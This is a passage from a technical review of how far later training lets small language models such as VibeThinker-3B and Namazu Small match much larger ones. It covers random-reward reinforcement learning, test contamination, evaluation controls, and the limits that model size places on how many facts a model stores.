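Some training gains occur only in certain model families. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding its answers at random. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on whether the answers were correct. Llama and OLMo models showed little or no improvement with random rewards.

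Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a limit of 20% in either direction. Within the limits, random rewards push a probability up as often as down, so the pushes cancel out. Beyond either limit, the net effect is to push it back. A token with a probability of 50% therefore stays roughly between 40% and 60%. For a token at 85%, the upper limit would be 102%, which is impossible, so only the lower limit has an effect and the net push is upwards. Training with random rewards therefore makes the model's usual choices more likely.

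Qwen2.5-Math-7B has a habit of writing solutions in the style of Python code without running it. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an account by one of the researchers, the share of such answers rose from about 65% to over 90% during reinforcement learning. These answers are more often correct, so the score rose too.

Wu and colleagues instead attribute the gains to contamination. They generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and trained the same Qwen model on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, but random rewards did not. This does not rule out the habit explanation, because code that never runs is little help with long decimal arithmetic. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*. They traced the retrieval of memorised answers to particular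 layers of the model, and could strengthen or suppress the gains on contaminated tests by adjusting certain neurons there. They also found signs of memorised problems in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama or OLMo models.

Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards can help even without contamination. They note that their training problems do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised those problems, but does not show that the test problems were absent from its data.

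A weak baseline probably explains much of the gain from random rewards. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with the official chat format and 72.2% without it. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, reports that changing the prompt alone added 19.4 points. Both differences are about as large as the random-reward gain, and neither required training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat better prompting.

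Many of the experiments on later training of small models used Qwen base models and tested them on MATH-500 or AIME 2024. Some of the measured gains may come from the models recalling answers or formatting them better. Larger Qwen models remember more test problems, which could also explain part of their advantage in reinforcement learning.

### Controls that settle a claim

The most useful control is a test written after the model was trained. *Seirênes* (2026) checks this by comparing contest dates with model release dates. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, so it is a clean test of a base model released in September 2024, such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but not of the Qwen3 versions released in August 2025. AIME 2026 is clean for both. The test must also be newer than any data used in later training. *Seirênes* could not rule out that its training problems overlapped with AIME 2024. Results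 on new contests, such as VibeThinker-3B's, therefore deserve more weight than results on old ones.

Even new tests can include problems similar to ones already online, as Balunovic and colleagues found for eight AIME 2025 problems, most of them easy. They test models within hours or days of a contest and combine several contests, which also reduces the error from having few questions.

Evaluators should run all the models on the same hardware and scoring software. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used scoring program marked only about 70% of MATH's own reference solutions as correct until they helped fix it in 2025. Other settings can differ between models. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature and using the proper chat format for each model, running small tests at least ten times, and reporting the spread of scores.

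A fair comparison of models' scores requires equal test-time compute, including the same number of attempts. When Balunovic and colleagues had models write 32 proofs for each problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and choose the best, GPT-5 earned 38% of the points. A judge who read some of the unselected proofs estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this selection.

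Finally, Robert and Qader recommend repeating a training method on at least one base model family other than Qwen, and adding a comparison run in which the training signal is random or empty. If a method works on Qwen but not on Llama or OLMo, or if random rewards work nearly as well, most of the gain probably came from the base model.

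## Small models that score like much larger ones

VibeThinker-3B, the Sina Weibo model that scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, meets some of these conditions. Xu and colleagues used contests held after their base model came out, averaged scores over up to 64 answers per problem, and added programming problems published only weeks before their June 2026 report. They did not repeat the recipe on a second family of base models or run the larger models under their own settings.

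### From a coding model to a reasoning model

VibeThinker-3B was built from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model from Alibaba's programming series. Sebastian Raschka, in *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, describes the architecture as the least surprising part of the model. The model has 36 layers, a width of 2,048 and an otherwise standard Qwen design. Xu and colleagues changed only the later training.

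They began with mathematics problems that had trusted answers and programming problems that had reliable tests. They then wrote new problems from these by combining concepts, altering the conditions or asking for a different result. The team labeled each new problem with the teacher models' majority answer and kept several complete solutions so that the model would learn more than one method. Their filters removed wrong solutions, badly posed problems and any text that overlapped with the test sets.

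In supervised fine-tuning, the model made five passes through all the data, which also covered science, general conversation and following instructions, and then two passes through only the long, hard solutions. Throughout, the team saved intermediate versions and tested each one on separate problem sets for each subject. For each subject, they picked the version that solved the most problems at least once in several attempts, even if another version did better on the first attempt, because reinforcement learning can build on unusual solutions that a model finds only sometimes. They then merged the weights of the chosen versions into one model.

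Before each round of reinforcement learning, the team dropped the problems that the current model always solved or never solved. They then used a version of GRPO that gives the most weight to problems the model solves about half the time. The weight of a problem *q* is

$$w(q) = \exp\left(-\gamma\, D\big(p(q)\,\|\,0.5\big)\right)$$

Here *p*(*q*) is the share of the model's attempts at problem *q* that were right, *D* measures how far that share is from one half, and *γ* is a positive constant that sets how quickly the weight falls as *D* grows. The weight is 1 when half the attempts succeed and smaller when nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. It multiplies the advantage of every answer to that problem.

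Without the weight, GRPO reinforces rare successes most strongly. If one of eight attempts succeeds, the right answer has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 when four succeed. If *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ, then *γ* = 1 gives the problem solved once a weight of 0.73, which lowers the advantage to about 1.9. With *γ* = 5, the weight is 0.21 and the advantage about 0.5. Lowering the advantage makes training steadier, because a single success in eight may be a lucky guess.

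The model trained on mathematics first, then code, then science, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer throughout. For their earlier 1.5B model, the team had raised the length limit in steps, which gave better results with less computation. At 3B, the early stage with a short limit damaged the model's long reasoning, and later training did not fully repair it. The team suspects that the 3B model started with better reasoning patterns, so cutting its answers short removed good reasoning instead of rambling.

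Once accuracy in mathematics had improved, a further stage rewarded shorter solutions. It changed the rewards of correct answers only, by an amount that depends on 1/length and averages zero. For example, three correct answers of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens would earn 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84 instead of 1 each. Wrong answers still earn nothing, however short they are.

Training on one subject after another can weaken skills learned earlier. To counter this, the team collected correct solutions from the versions of the model saved after training on mathematics, code and science, and fine-tuned a single model on all of them. They call this self-distillation because the solutions come from earlier versions of the same model. They favoured solutions to which the model being trained assigned fairly low probability, measured by the average negative log-probability per token, because it would learn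 little from solutions it already found likely. They discarded the least likely solutions, which often contained formatting errors or noise. A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow detailed instructions.

### Scores against a 3B model and a 744B model

The table compares VibeThinker-3B with SmolLM3, which has the same parameter count, and with GLM-5, which has 744B total and 40B active parameters. The first three score columns are percentages.

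| Test | SmolLM3 | VibeThinker-3B | GLM-5 | Lead over SmolLM3 (log-odds) | Deficit to GLM-5 (points) | Deficit to GLM-5 (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 41.0 | 94.3 | 95.8 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 26.0 | 89.3 | 97.9 | 3.2 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 28.7 | 76.4 | 82.5 | 2.1 | 6.1 | 0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 29.1 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 2.3 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| OJBench | 5.2 | 38.6 | 55.0 | 2.4 | 16.4 | 0.7 |
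| GPQA-Diamond | 41.7 | 70.2 | 86.0 | 1.2 | 15.8 | 1.0 |

VibeThinker-3B leads SmolLM3, a model of the same size, by 48 to 63 points on the three mathematics tests. But SmolLM3 is a weak baseline, because its developers built it as a general multilingual model and it scored lower on all three tests than every other small model in the comparison. Qwen3.5-4B, which is a third larger than VibeThinker-3B, scored 84.0% on AIME 2026, 73.8% on HMMT and 48.7% on IMO-AnswerBench. VibeThinker-3B leads it by 1.1 to 1.2 in log-odds on each test, which is about three times the odds of a right answer. This lead is a better estimate of how much an unusually good training recipe adds to an already good one.

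GLM-5 has about 250 times as many total parameters as the 3B model and 13 times as many active ones, but it scores only 1.5 points higher on AIME 2026, less than half the value of one problem. AIME is now too easy to separate models at this level. Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.7% and Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 93.3%, both lower than the 3B model.

GLM-5's lead over VibeThinker-3B is wider on harder tests, reaching 16.4 points on OJBench. Much of this widening occurs because scores on the easy tests are close to 100%, which leaves little room for a gap. In log-odds, the lead is almost the same on AIME and the much harder IMO-AnswerBench, and it rises only from 0.4 on LiveCodeBench to 0.7 on OJBench. The one large log-odds gap in mathematics is on HMMT, where GLM-5 misses about one answer in 48 and VibeThinker-3B about one in nine. With scores this close to 100%, a few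 problems can change the log-odds a lot.

Even the OJBench gap may come more from GLM-5's training than from its size. VibeThinker-3B scored 38.6% on OJBench, above DeepSeek R1 0528 (671B total parameters, 33.6%) and Qwen3-235B (32.5%), and just below GPT-OSS-120B (41.5%). If harder programming simply required more parameters, a 3B model should not score in the same range as these models.

On GPQA-Diamond, however, which requires specialist facts, VibeThinker-3B scores below all 22 large or proprietary models that Xu and colleagues list, from GPT-OSS-20B to Gemini 3 Pro. They hypothesize that reasoning compresses into few parameters while factual knowledge needs many. But size cannot fully explain the gap, because Qwen3.5-4B scored 76.2%, six points above VibeThinker-3B. VibeThinker-3B may know less science than a 3B model could because its base model was trained for programming and its fine-tuning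 used mostly checkable problems.

### What could distort the comparison

Raschka points out that the report has no controlled ablations, which are experiments that remove one stage at a time, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the weighting formula, the length reward, the self-distillation or the new problems. A single step can have a large effect. In *Limite 1B* (2026), merging several saved versions of a 1B base model into one, before any fine-tuning, raised its scores with a chain of thought from 16.9% to 34.1% on AIME 2026 and from 73.4% to 81.5% on MATH-500. Without a chain of thought, its GSM8K score fell from 80.5% to 63.5%, possibly because the example solutions in the prompt suited that test poorly. VibeThinker-3B's recipe also merges saved versions, so that step alone might account for a good part of its gain. The lack of ablations makes the recipe harder to learn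 from but doesn't invalidate the final scores.

The other models' scores came from published reports, leaderboards and official records, so each model ran under different settings. VibeThinker-3B's answers could run to the model's maximum length. A language model also helped judge its mathematical answers, because rule-based checkers can reject a correct answer written in an unusual form. Another model tested with a stricter checker or a shorter limit would have scored lower for reasons unrelated to its ability. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw scores move so far with such settings that these differences could easily reverse the order of VibeThinker-3B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 on AIME. They are very unlikely to explain a 53-point lead over SmolLM3. Xu and colleagues have released VibeThinker-3B, so other evaluators can test all of these models under the same settings.

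The highest figures, such as 95.4% on HMMT, come from the 32-solution voting method, not single attempts. Xu and colleagues give such figures only for their own model, and comparing them with a rival's single-attempt scores is unfair because larger models also improve with more attempts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) collected 80 answers to each of 186 recent competition problems from GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For both models, the chance that at least one answer was right rose with the number of attempts, reaching 93.6% for GPT-OSS-20B at high reasoning effort and 94.6% for the Qwen model with all 80. When a program had to choose one answer without seeing the solution, accuracy fell to 81.7% and 86.6%, respectively.

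Extra attempts also helped VibeThinker-3B much less on questions that depend on factual knowledge. They raised its log-odds of a correct answer by about 0.9 on HMMT and 0.7 on AIME 2026, but only 0.1 on GPQA-Diamond, where the score went from 70.2% to 72.9%. The model can find a faulty step by rereading its own solutions, but it cannot recover a chemical property it never learned.

Xu and colleagues do not name their teacher models or give their sizes, so outsiders cannot tell how large a model the recipe needed. The later stages relied less on teachers, since most of the rewards came from answer checks and program tests, and the self-distillation used the model's own solutions. The report gives only the final scores, not those from before reinforcement learning, so readers cannot tell how far that stage moved the model beyond imitation. It also omits the computing time, so developers cannot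 compare it with the time needed to train a larger model less intensively.

### New contests as a check for contamination

Contamination is a serious concern because the report gives no cut-off date for the training data. The base model is older than AIME 2026, but the problems used for fine-tuning may not be. Xu and colleagues searched the training data for phrases that also appear in the tests, but this method misses reworded problems. They did leave out AIME 2024, for which Balunovic and colleagues found strong signs of contamination.

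Their best evidence against it comes from LeetCode, a website that holds regular programming contests. They had the model write four independent Python programs for each of the 32 problems in eight contests held from 25 April to 31 May 2026. Of these 128 first submissions, 123 passed all the hidden tests. The Decoder's *Sina's open model VibeThinker-3B aims to show reasoning compresses well* mistakenly describes them as 128 problems. It also places the contests after the end of training, which is consistent with the report being dated two weeks after the last contest.

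| Model | Submissions accepted (of 128) | Share (%) | OJBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 128 | 100.0 | not given |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 124 | 96.9 | not given |
| VibeThinker-3B | 123 | 96.1 | 38.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 116 | 90.6 | 54.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 111 | 86.7 | not given |
| GLM-5 | 98 | 76.6 | 55.0 |

The result makes it very unlikely that VibeThinker-3B solves programming problems only by recalling solutions. The ranking is much less informative. Four of the model's five failures came from one contest, in which eight of the fourteen models tested had exactly 12 of 16 submissions accepted, probably because they all failed the same hard problem. Most of the other problems were easy for the stronger models, and a single problem is worth 3.1 points, so the contests cannot distinguish VibeThinker-3B from Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 (95.3%).

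GLM-5's result also looks odd, because it passed 25 fewer submissions than VibeThinker-3B here despite a clear lead on both LiveCodeBench and OJBench. The contests may favour the short, self-contained programs that Xu and colleagues trained for, or GLM-5 may have run with less favourable settings, since the comparison draws on LeetCode's public ranking of language models. Programming contests do not directly measure mathematical ability, but a mathematics contest held after VibeThinker-3B's release would test the AIME and HMMT results in the same way.

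### Why a smaller experiment found a limit at 3B

VibeThinker-3B's results are evidence against an earlier belief, also mentioned by The Decoder, that small models reach a limit on multi-step reasoning. Yadav and colleagues found such a limit at about 3B parameters. Below that size, adding the hardest MATH problems to reinforcement learning lowered accuracy. Their models and VibeThinker-3B both started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 generation, although Xu and colleagues used the programming version for VibeThinker-3B. The difference in results is therefore more likely to come from later training than from the base model.

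One such difference is the training before reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B for seven passes on teacher-written solutions, whereas Yadav and colleagues only briefly taught their models the answer format. During reinforcement learning, VibeThinker-3B could write more than 80 times as many tokens per answer as the models in the smaller experiment.

Xu and colleagues also removed or played down the problems that their model almost never solved, while Yadav and colleagues kept them. The boundary therefore reflects which problems a model could learn from under restrictive settings, and it moves when a developer prepares the model better or lets it write longer answers.

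The results for *Limite 1B* provide evidence about models smaller than VibeThinker-3B. This 1B model solves a third of AIME 2026 problems before any fine-tuning, well above what a fixed boundary at 3B would suggest. It is still uncertain how far reinforcement learning could take such a model on much harder problems.

### Namazu Small against a model four times its size

A second example has a better baseline. Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (25 November 2026) introduced a model built on the base version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, a mixture-of-experts model with 30B total and 3B active parameters. Sakana AI did the mid-training and all later stages itself. It compared the result with Nvidia's finished Nano, which was trained from the same base, and with Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120B total and 12B active parameters.

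Sakana AI used 25 tests in three groups. The table gives the average score in each group.

| Type of test | Number of tests | Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | Nemotron 3 Super (120B) | Namazu Small (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research with web search | 9 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Long documents and instructions | 8 | 53.9 | 56.4 | 67.1 |
| Knowledge | 8 | 47.6 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| All tests | 25 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

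Starting from Nano, Sakana AI's training added 9.8 points on average, while moving to Super, a model four times as large, added 6.0. The training helped more on long documents and instructions (13.2 points versus 2.5), and the larger model helped more on knowledge (10.2 versus 5.6). Nano and Super may differ in training as well as size, so the gains from moving to Super are only a rough estimate of the effect of size.

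Among the knowledge tests, Namazu Small improved on Nano by about 10 points on a test of Japanese law and on the Japanese version of a medical test, where careful reading and reasoning can help. But on SimpleQA Verified, which asks short factual questions that the model must answer from memory, it scored 6.8%, compared with 9.1% for Nano and 18.1% for Super. On a Japanese test of the same kind, it scored 8.0%, compared with 9.2% for Nano and 24.9% for Super. Sakana AI acknowledges that performance improved little when the model had to rely on its own knowledge.

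Namazu Small and Super were also closer than their averages suggest, with Namazu Small scoring higher on 13 of the 25 tests and lower on 12. Its largest lead was on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, where it scored 73.5% against Super's 36.1%. Super would have the higher average if Namazu Small's four largest wins were excluded. Sakana AI chose tests that match the work it designed the model for, so a different selection could easily have put Super ahead.

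Namazu Small's results support the claim that later training can improve scores on chosen tasks more than a fourfold increase in size, but they provide little evidence about hard reasoning problems because none of the 25 tests is a mathematics or programming competition. Faisal (2026), in *Sakana's 30B Namazu Small Beats Nvidia's 120B Nemotron Super on 25 Benchmarks*, reports that Sakana AI published neither weights nor an interface for developers on launch day, so outside researchers could not immediately test the model on such competitions themselves.

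### Phi-4-reasoning and small puzzle solvers

Small models had matched much larger ones on some tests before VibeThinker-3B. One was Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, the 14B model from 2025 that led Beesetty's group of nine. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, its Plus version scored 81.9% on GPQA-Diamond, against 81.0% for DeepSeek R1 0528, which has 48 times as many parameters. The Plus version was far behind R1 in mathematics, scoring 68.4% against 87.5% on AIME 2025 and 46.2% against 60.8% on IMO-AnswerBench.

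A year later, VibeThinker-3B showed the opposite pattern. It beat the same DeepSeek model on AIME 2025 (91.4%) and IMO-AnswerBench (76.4%), but was almost 11 points behind it on GPQA-Diamond. The Phi model shows that 14B parameters are enough for a high GPQA score, so some small models can do well on a test that demands specialist facts.

Some puzzle solvers are smaller still, and their results depend on architecture as well as size and training. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed at Samsung in 2025, has 7 million parameters and two layers. It takes a puzzle grid, drafts an answer, and passes the draft through the same two layers many times to correct it. Reusing the layers gives it many steps of computation in sequence without more parameters, much as writing out steps does for a language model. After training on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles and shuffled versions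 of them, it solved 87% of a set of very hard ones. An earlier solver of the same general kind, with 27 million parameters, had solved 55%. The smaller network did better because of its design. Unlike a language model, it has to be trained separately for each type of puzzle and cannot read an AIME problem, so its parameter count is not comparable with that of a 3B language model.

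## Tests that separate stored facts from reasoning

VibeThinker-3B and Namazu Small lagged larger models most clearly on questions that depend on memory. One explanation is that parameter count limits how much a model can store more than it limits how well the model can reason. A model can store a method once, such as checking a solution by substituting it back into the equation, and use it on any number of problems. But it cannot deduce the year a particular museum opened from other facts, so it needs separate space for each such year.

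### Questions that reasoning cannot answer

Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, built Incompressible Knowledge Probes to measure only this kind of knowledge. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the test's 1,400 questions, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database, and ask for facts such as the year a university was founded. A further 345 ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li left out questions that a model could answer by applying a rule, such as arithmetic on dates, and later dropped 89, nearly all because they could refer to more than one person or place.

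Li graded the obscurity of questions using a sequence of six models, from a 0.5B Qwen model up to Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six got wrong. A model's score is the average of its seven tier scores, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

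For 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the scores follow a straight line against the logarithm of size:

$$\text{score} \approx 24.2 + 15.9 \log_{10} N$$

*N* is the total parameter count in billions, and the score is in percent. The constant 24.2 follows from Li's published size estimates. A 3B model should score about 32% and a 1T model about 72%. Size explains 91% of the variation, far more than it does in the comparisons of reasoning scores across developers.

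Part of this relation comes from the design. The smallest model on the ladder gets the first tier right and the other six wrong by definition, so it scores about 14%. The trillion-parameter model gets five tiers right and scores about 71%. A line through those two scores already rises by 17 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. The evidence for the relation comes from the other 88 open models, which were not used to define the tiers but lie close to the same line.

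For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explain 41%. An earlier controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li is consistent with this. They trained models with 32 experts on invented biographies, and these models used only 8.8% of their parameters for each token but stored just 1.3 times fewer facts than dense models of the same total size.

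Test-time compute helped little when Li tested 30 models with and without a chain of thought. The chain of thought added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions. It helped far more on the grade-school word problems in Kurtulush's comparison.

### The Densing Law

Small models have nevertheless caught up with much larger, older ones on many tests. Xiao and colleagues measured how fast this happened using capability density, the ratio of a model's effective size to its actual size in parameters. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model trained on one trillion tokens would need to match the model's scores on MMLU, MATH, a set of hard reasoning tasks called BBH, and two sets of short programming exercises.

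Across 29 open base models, they fitted the highest density that any model had reached by each date:

$$\ln \rho_{\max} = 0.0073\,t + B$$

Here *t* is the number of days since February 2023 and *B* is a constant. Maximum density therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 51 models and gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year.

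Some of this growth comes from longer training. The reference model is always trained on one trillion tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion. Under the standard scaling law, training an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens instead of one trillion lowers its loss as much as enlarging it to about 23B would, which alone would nearly triple its density. Xiao and colleagues trained reference models of only up to 0.8B parameters, so most effective sizes are extrapolations. They also acknowledge that some developers put fine-tuning data into pretraining, which may have contaminated the tests.

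Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 points to its score on Li's questions. If the number of facts a model stores per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, scores at a fixed size should rise by about 1.3 points a month. Across 100 open-weight models released from September 2023 to June 2026, Li found a gain of 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is indistinguishable from zero.

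That comparison is slightly unfair, because the Densing Law describes the best model at each date and Li's trend describes all of them. A fairer check applies the same regression to several tests. Li did this with scores that developers had published:

| Test | Models | Variation explained by size (R²) | Change at fixed size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompressible Knowledge Probes | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 |
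| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 |

On GPQA-Diamond, scores for models of a given size rose about 24 points a year, compared with about one point or less on the two tests of pure recall. Both findings can therefore be true. Better training made models of a given size much better at applying what they know and at common academic knowledge, but it added few if any obscure facts. The SimpleQA row is based on only ten models. The GPQA-Diamond gain also includes the effect of longer chains of thought, so it overstates what training added to the weights.

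Refusals could have hidden some growth in knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 21.5 points lower overall. If newer open models also refuse more often, Li's scoring understates how many facts they store.

An independent check makes a large hidden gain unlikely. Benjamin and Lawrence's *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* examined the first version of the study, which subtracted a point for each wrong answer and so favoured cautious models. The trend was within 0.4 points a month of zero in every variation of the analysis they tried. The two scoring rules treat caution in opposite ways, but growth was not near the predicted rate under either.

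The straight-line relation and the advantage of total over active parameters also held up in Benjamin and Lawrence's checks, although they attribute part of that advantage to the narrow range of active sizes. The estimates of undisclosed model sizes did not hold up. Benjamin and Lawrence found that the code had raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The test can be used to rank models roughly by stored knowledge, but its estimates of a closed model's size are too imprecise to be useful.

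### How many facts fit in a model

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a museum opened in one of 500 equally likely years, recording the year takes about 9 bits. Researchers can estimate a model's capacity in bits by training it on more random facts than it can hold and measuring how much it retains.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models on randomly generated facts about invented people. They varied the number of people and the size of the model, then calculated the minimum number of bits each model must have stored to reach its accuracy. Across many model sizes and designs, capacity settled at 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, compared with 1 bit after 100 exposures. The models could answer questions about the people, so they had not merely memorised sentences.

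Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers on random strings, which have no pattern to learn. They measured how many fewer bits were needed to encode the strings using each model. This reduction grew with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

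The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 for small transformers that memorised random labels. These storage figures are not comparable with Wang and colleagues' 0.008 bits per parameter for inference.

The table shows how many facts of three lengths would fit if a model used its full capacity. One of the invented biographies has a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, which take 47.6 bits in total. (The city where the person works follows from the employer, so it adds nothing.)

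| Fact | Bits | 3B model, 2 bits per parameter | 3B model, 3.6 bits | 1T model, 2 bits | 1T model, 3.6 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year out of 500 | 9 | 670 million | 1.2 billion | 220 billion | 400 billion |
| One name out of 10 million | 23 | 260 million | 470 million | 87 billion | 157 billion |
| One invented biography | 47.6 | 130 million | 230 million | 42 billion | 76 billion |

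These figures are upper bounds. Real models also need parameters for grammar, several languages and methods of reasoning, and most facts on the web appear far fewer than 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found that capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold when seven-eighths of the training tokens carried no useful facts and each useful fact appeared 100 times. A 3B model would then hold about 3 million biographies instead of 130 million. Compressing the weights to four bits each, which saves memory on small devices, cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter, but compressing them to eight bits did not reduce it.

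Marking the start of each useful passage with a special token reduced the loss in stored facts caused by useless text from 20-fold to twofold, because the models learned which text was worth storing. Training quality can therefore change the number of facts a model of a given size holds by a factor of ten, at least in a controlled setting.

This weakens the claim that facts are strictly incompressible. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which would fit in a 7B model at 2 bits per parameter. Yet the fitted line predicts a score of about 38% for a 7B model on Li's questions, many of which concern places and institutions with Wikipedia pages. Current small models probably store far fewer such facts than they could. The flat trend may therefore reflect developers' training choices as well as a limit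 imposed by size.

How often a fact appears in the training text also affects whether a model recalls it. Li found that, for widely documented places and institutions, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. A page that mentions a bridge gives its name but seldom its opening date. Larger models recall facts that are mentioned more rarely, which would explain why each tenfold increase in size adds a roughly constant number of points.

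### The compression-coverage hypothesis

Xu and colleagues explain VibeThinker-3B's uneven scores similarly, with what they call the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. They argue that reasoning with checkable answers consists of searching, applying constraints, correcting errors and combining steps, and that these skills compress into a small reusable core. In their view, general knowledge needs many parameters because it has to cover many unrelated facts and rare situations.

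If they are right, better training at a fixed size should raise reasoning scores much more than recall. The flat trend on obscure facts and the results for Namazu Small both support this. Extra training raised Namazu Small's average score in all three groups of tests but lowered its score on SimpleQA.

VibeThinker-3B's low GPQA-Diamond score, the main evidence that Xu and colleagues cite, is less convincing. Their tables show that from Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B, two Alibaba models of the same size, the GPQA-Diamond score rose from 65.8% to 76.2%, while the IMO-AnswerBench score fell from 51.6% to 48.7%. If the first test measured coverage and the second measured compressible reasoning, the hypothesis would predict the opposite. In Li's comparison, GPQA-Diamond was also the test on which size explained least and scores rose fastest. A specialist question often requires both a fact and several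 steps of inference, so a low score could come from lacking either one. A low score on SimpleQA would be better evidence, but the VibeThinker report does not include that test.

OJBench is a programming test with automatic checks, which puts it on the compressible side, yet VibeThinker-3B trails GLM-5 on it by 16 points. One possible reason is that hard programming also depends on stored knowledge, since contest programmers rely on known algorithms and have to invent the right one if they don't know it. But the 3B model also beat some much larger models on this test, so the training recipe may explain much of the gap.

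In the invented worlds, drawing conclusions in one pass appeared to need more parameters than storing the facts, so the hypothesis can apply at most to reasoning that a model writes out. The evidence for the half of the hypothesis about coverage is stronger, but it mainly concerns rare facts. Small models have kept improving on common academic knowledge.

### Looking facts up

If a small model lacks only facts, a search tool should close its gap with larger models. The Japanese financial examinations are a good test of this because missing knowledge caused most of the errors. Without tools, the best open-weight model trailed Claude Fable 5 by 12 points. When Sugiura and colleagues gave the models a terminal and web access, every model improved and the gap shrank to about 4 points.

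The gap narrowed partly because Claude Fable 5 had little room to improve. The terminal also let models run calculations, but calculation errors had been rare, so most of the improvement probably came from looking things up. The result may not carry over to harder problems. The answer to a tax exam question is usually in a statute, and the question suggests what to search for. In an olympiad problem, recognising which theorem applies is often the hard part, and a model that has never stored the theorem may not know to look for it.

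Supplying missing information can even widen the gap between larger and smaller models, as the hints did in the *DecoyCount* photograph test, so part of a larger model's advantage may come from how well it applies the information it is given.
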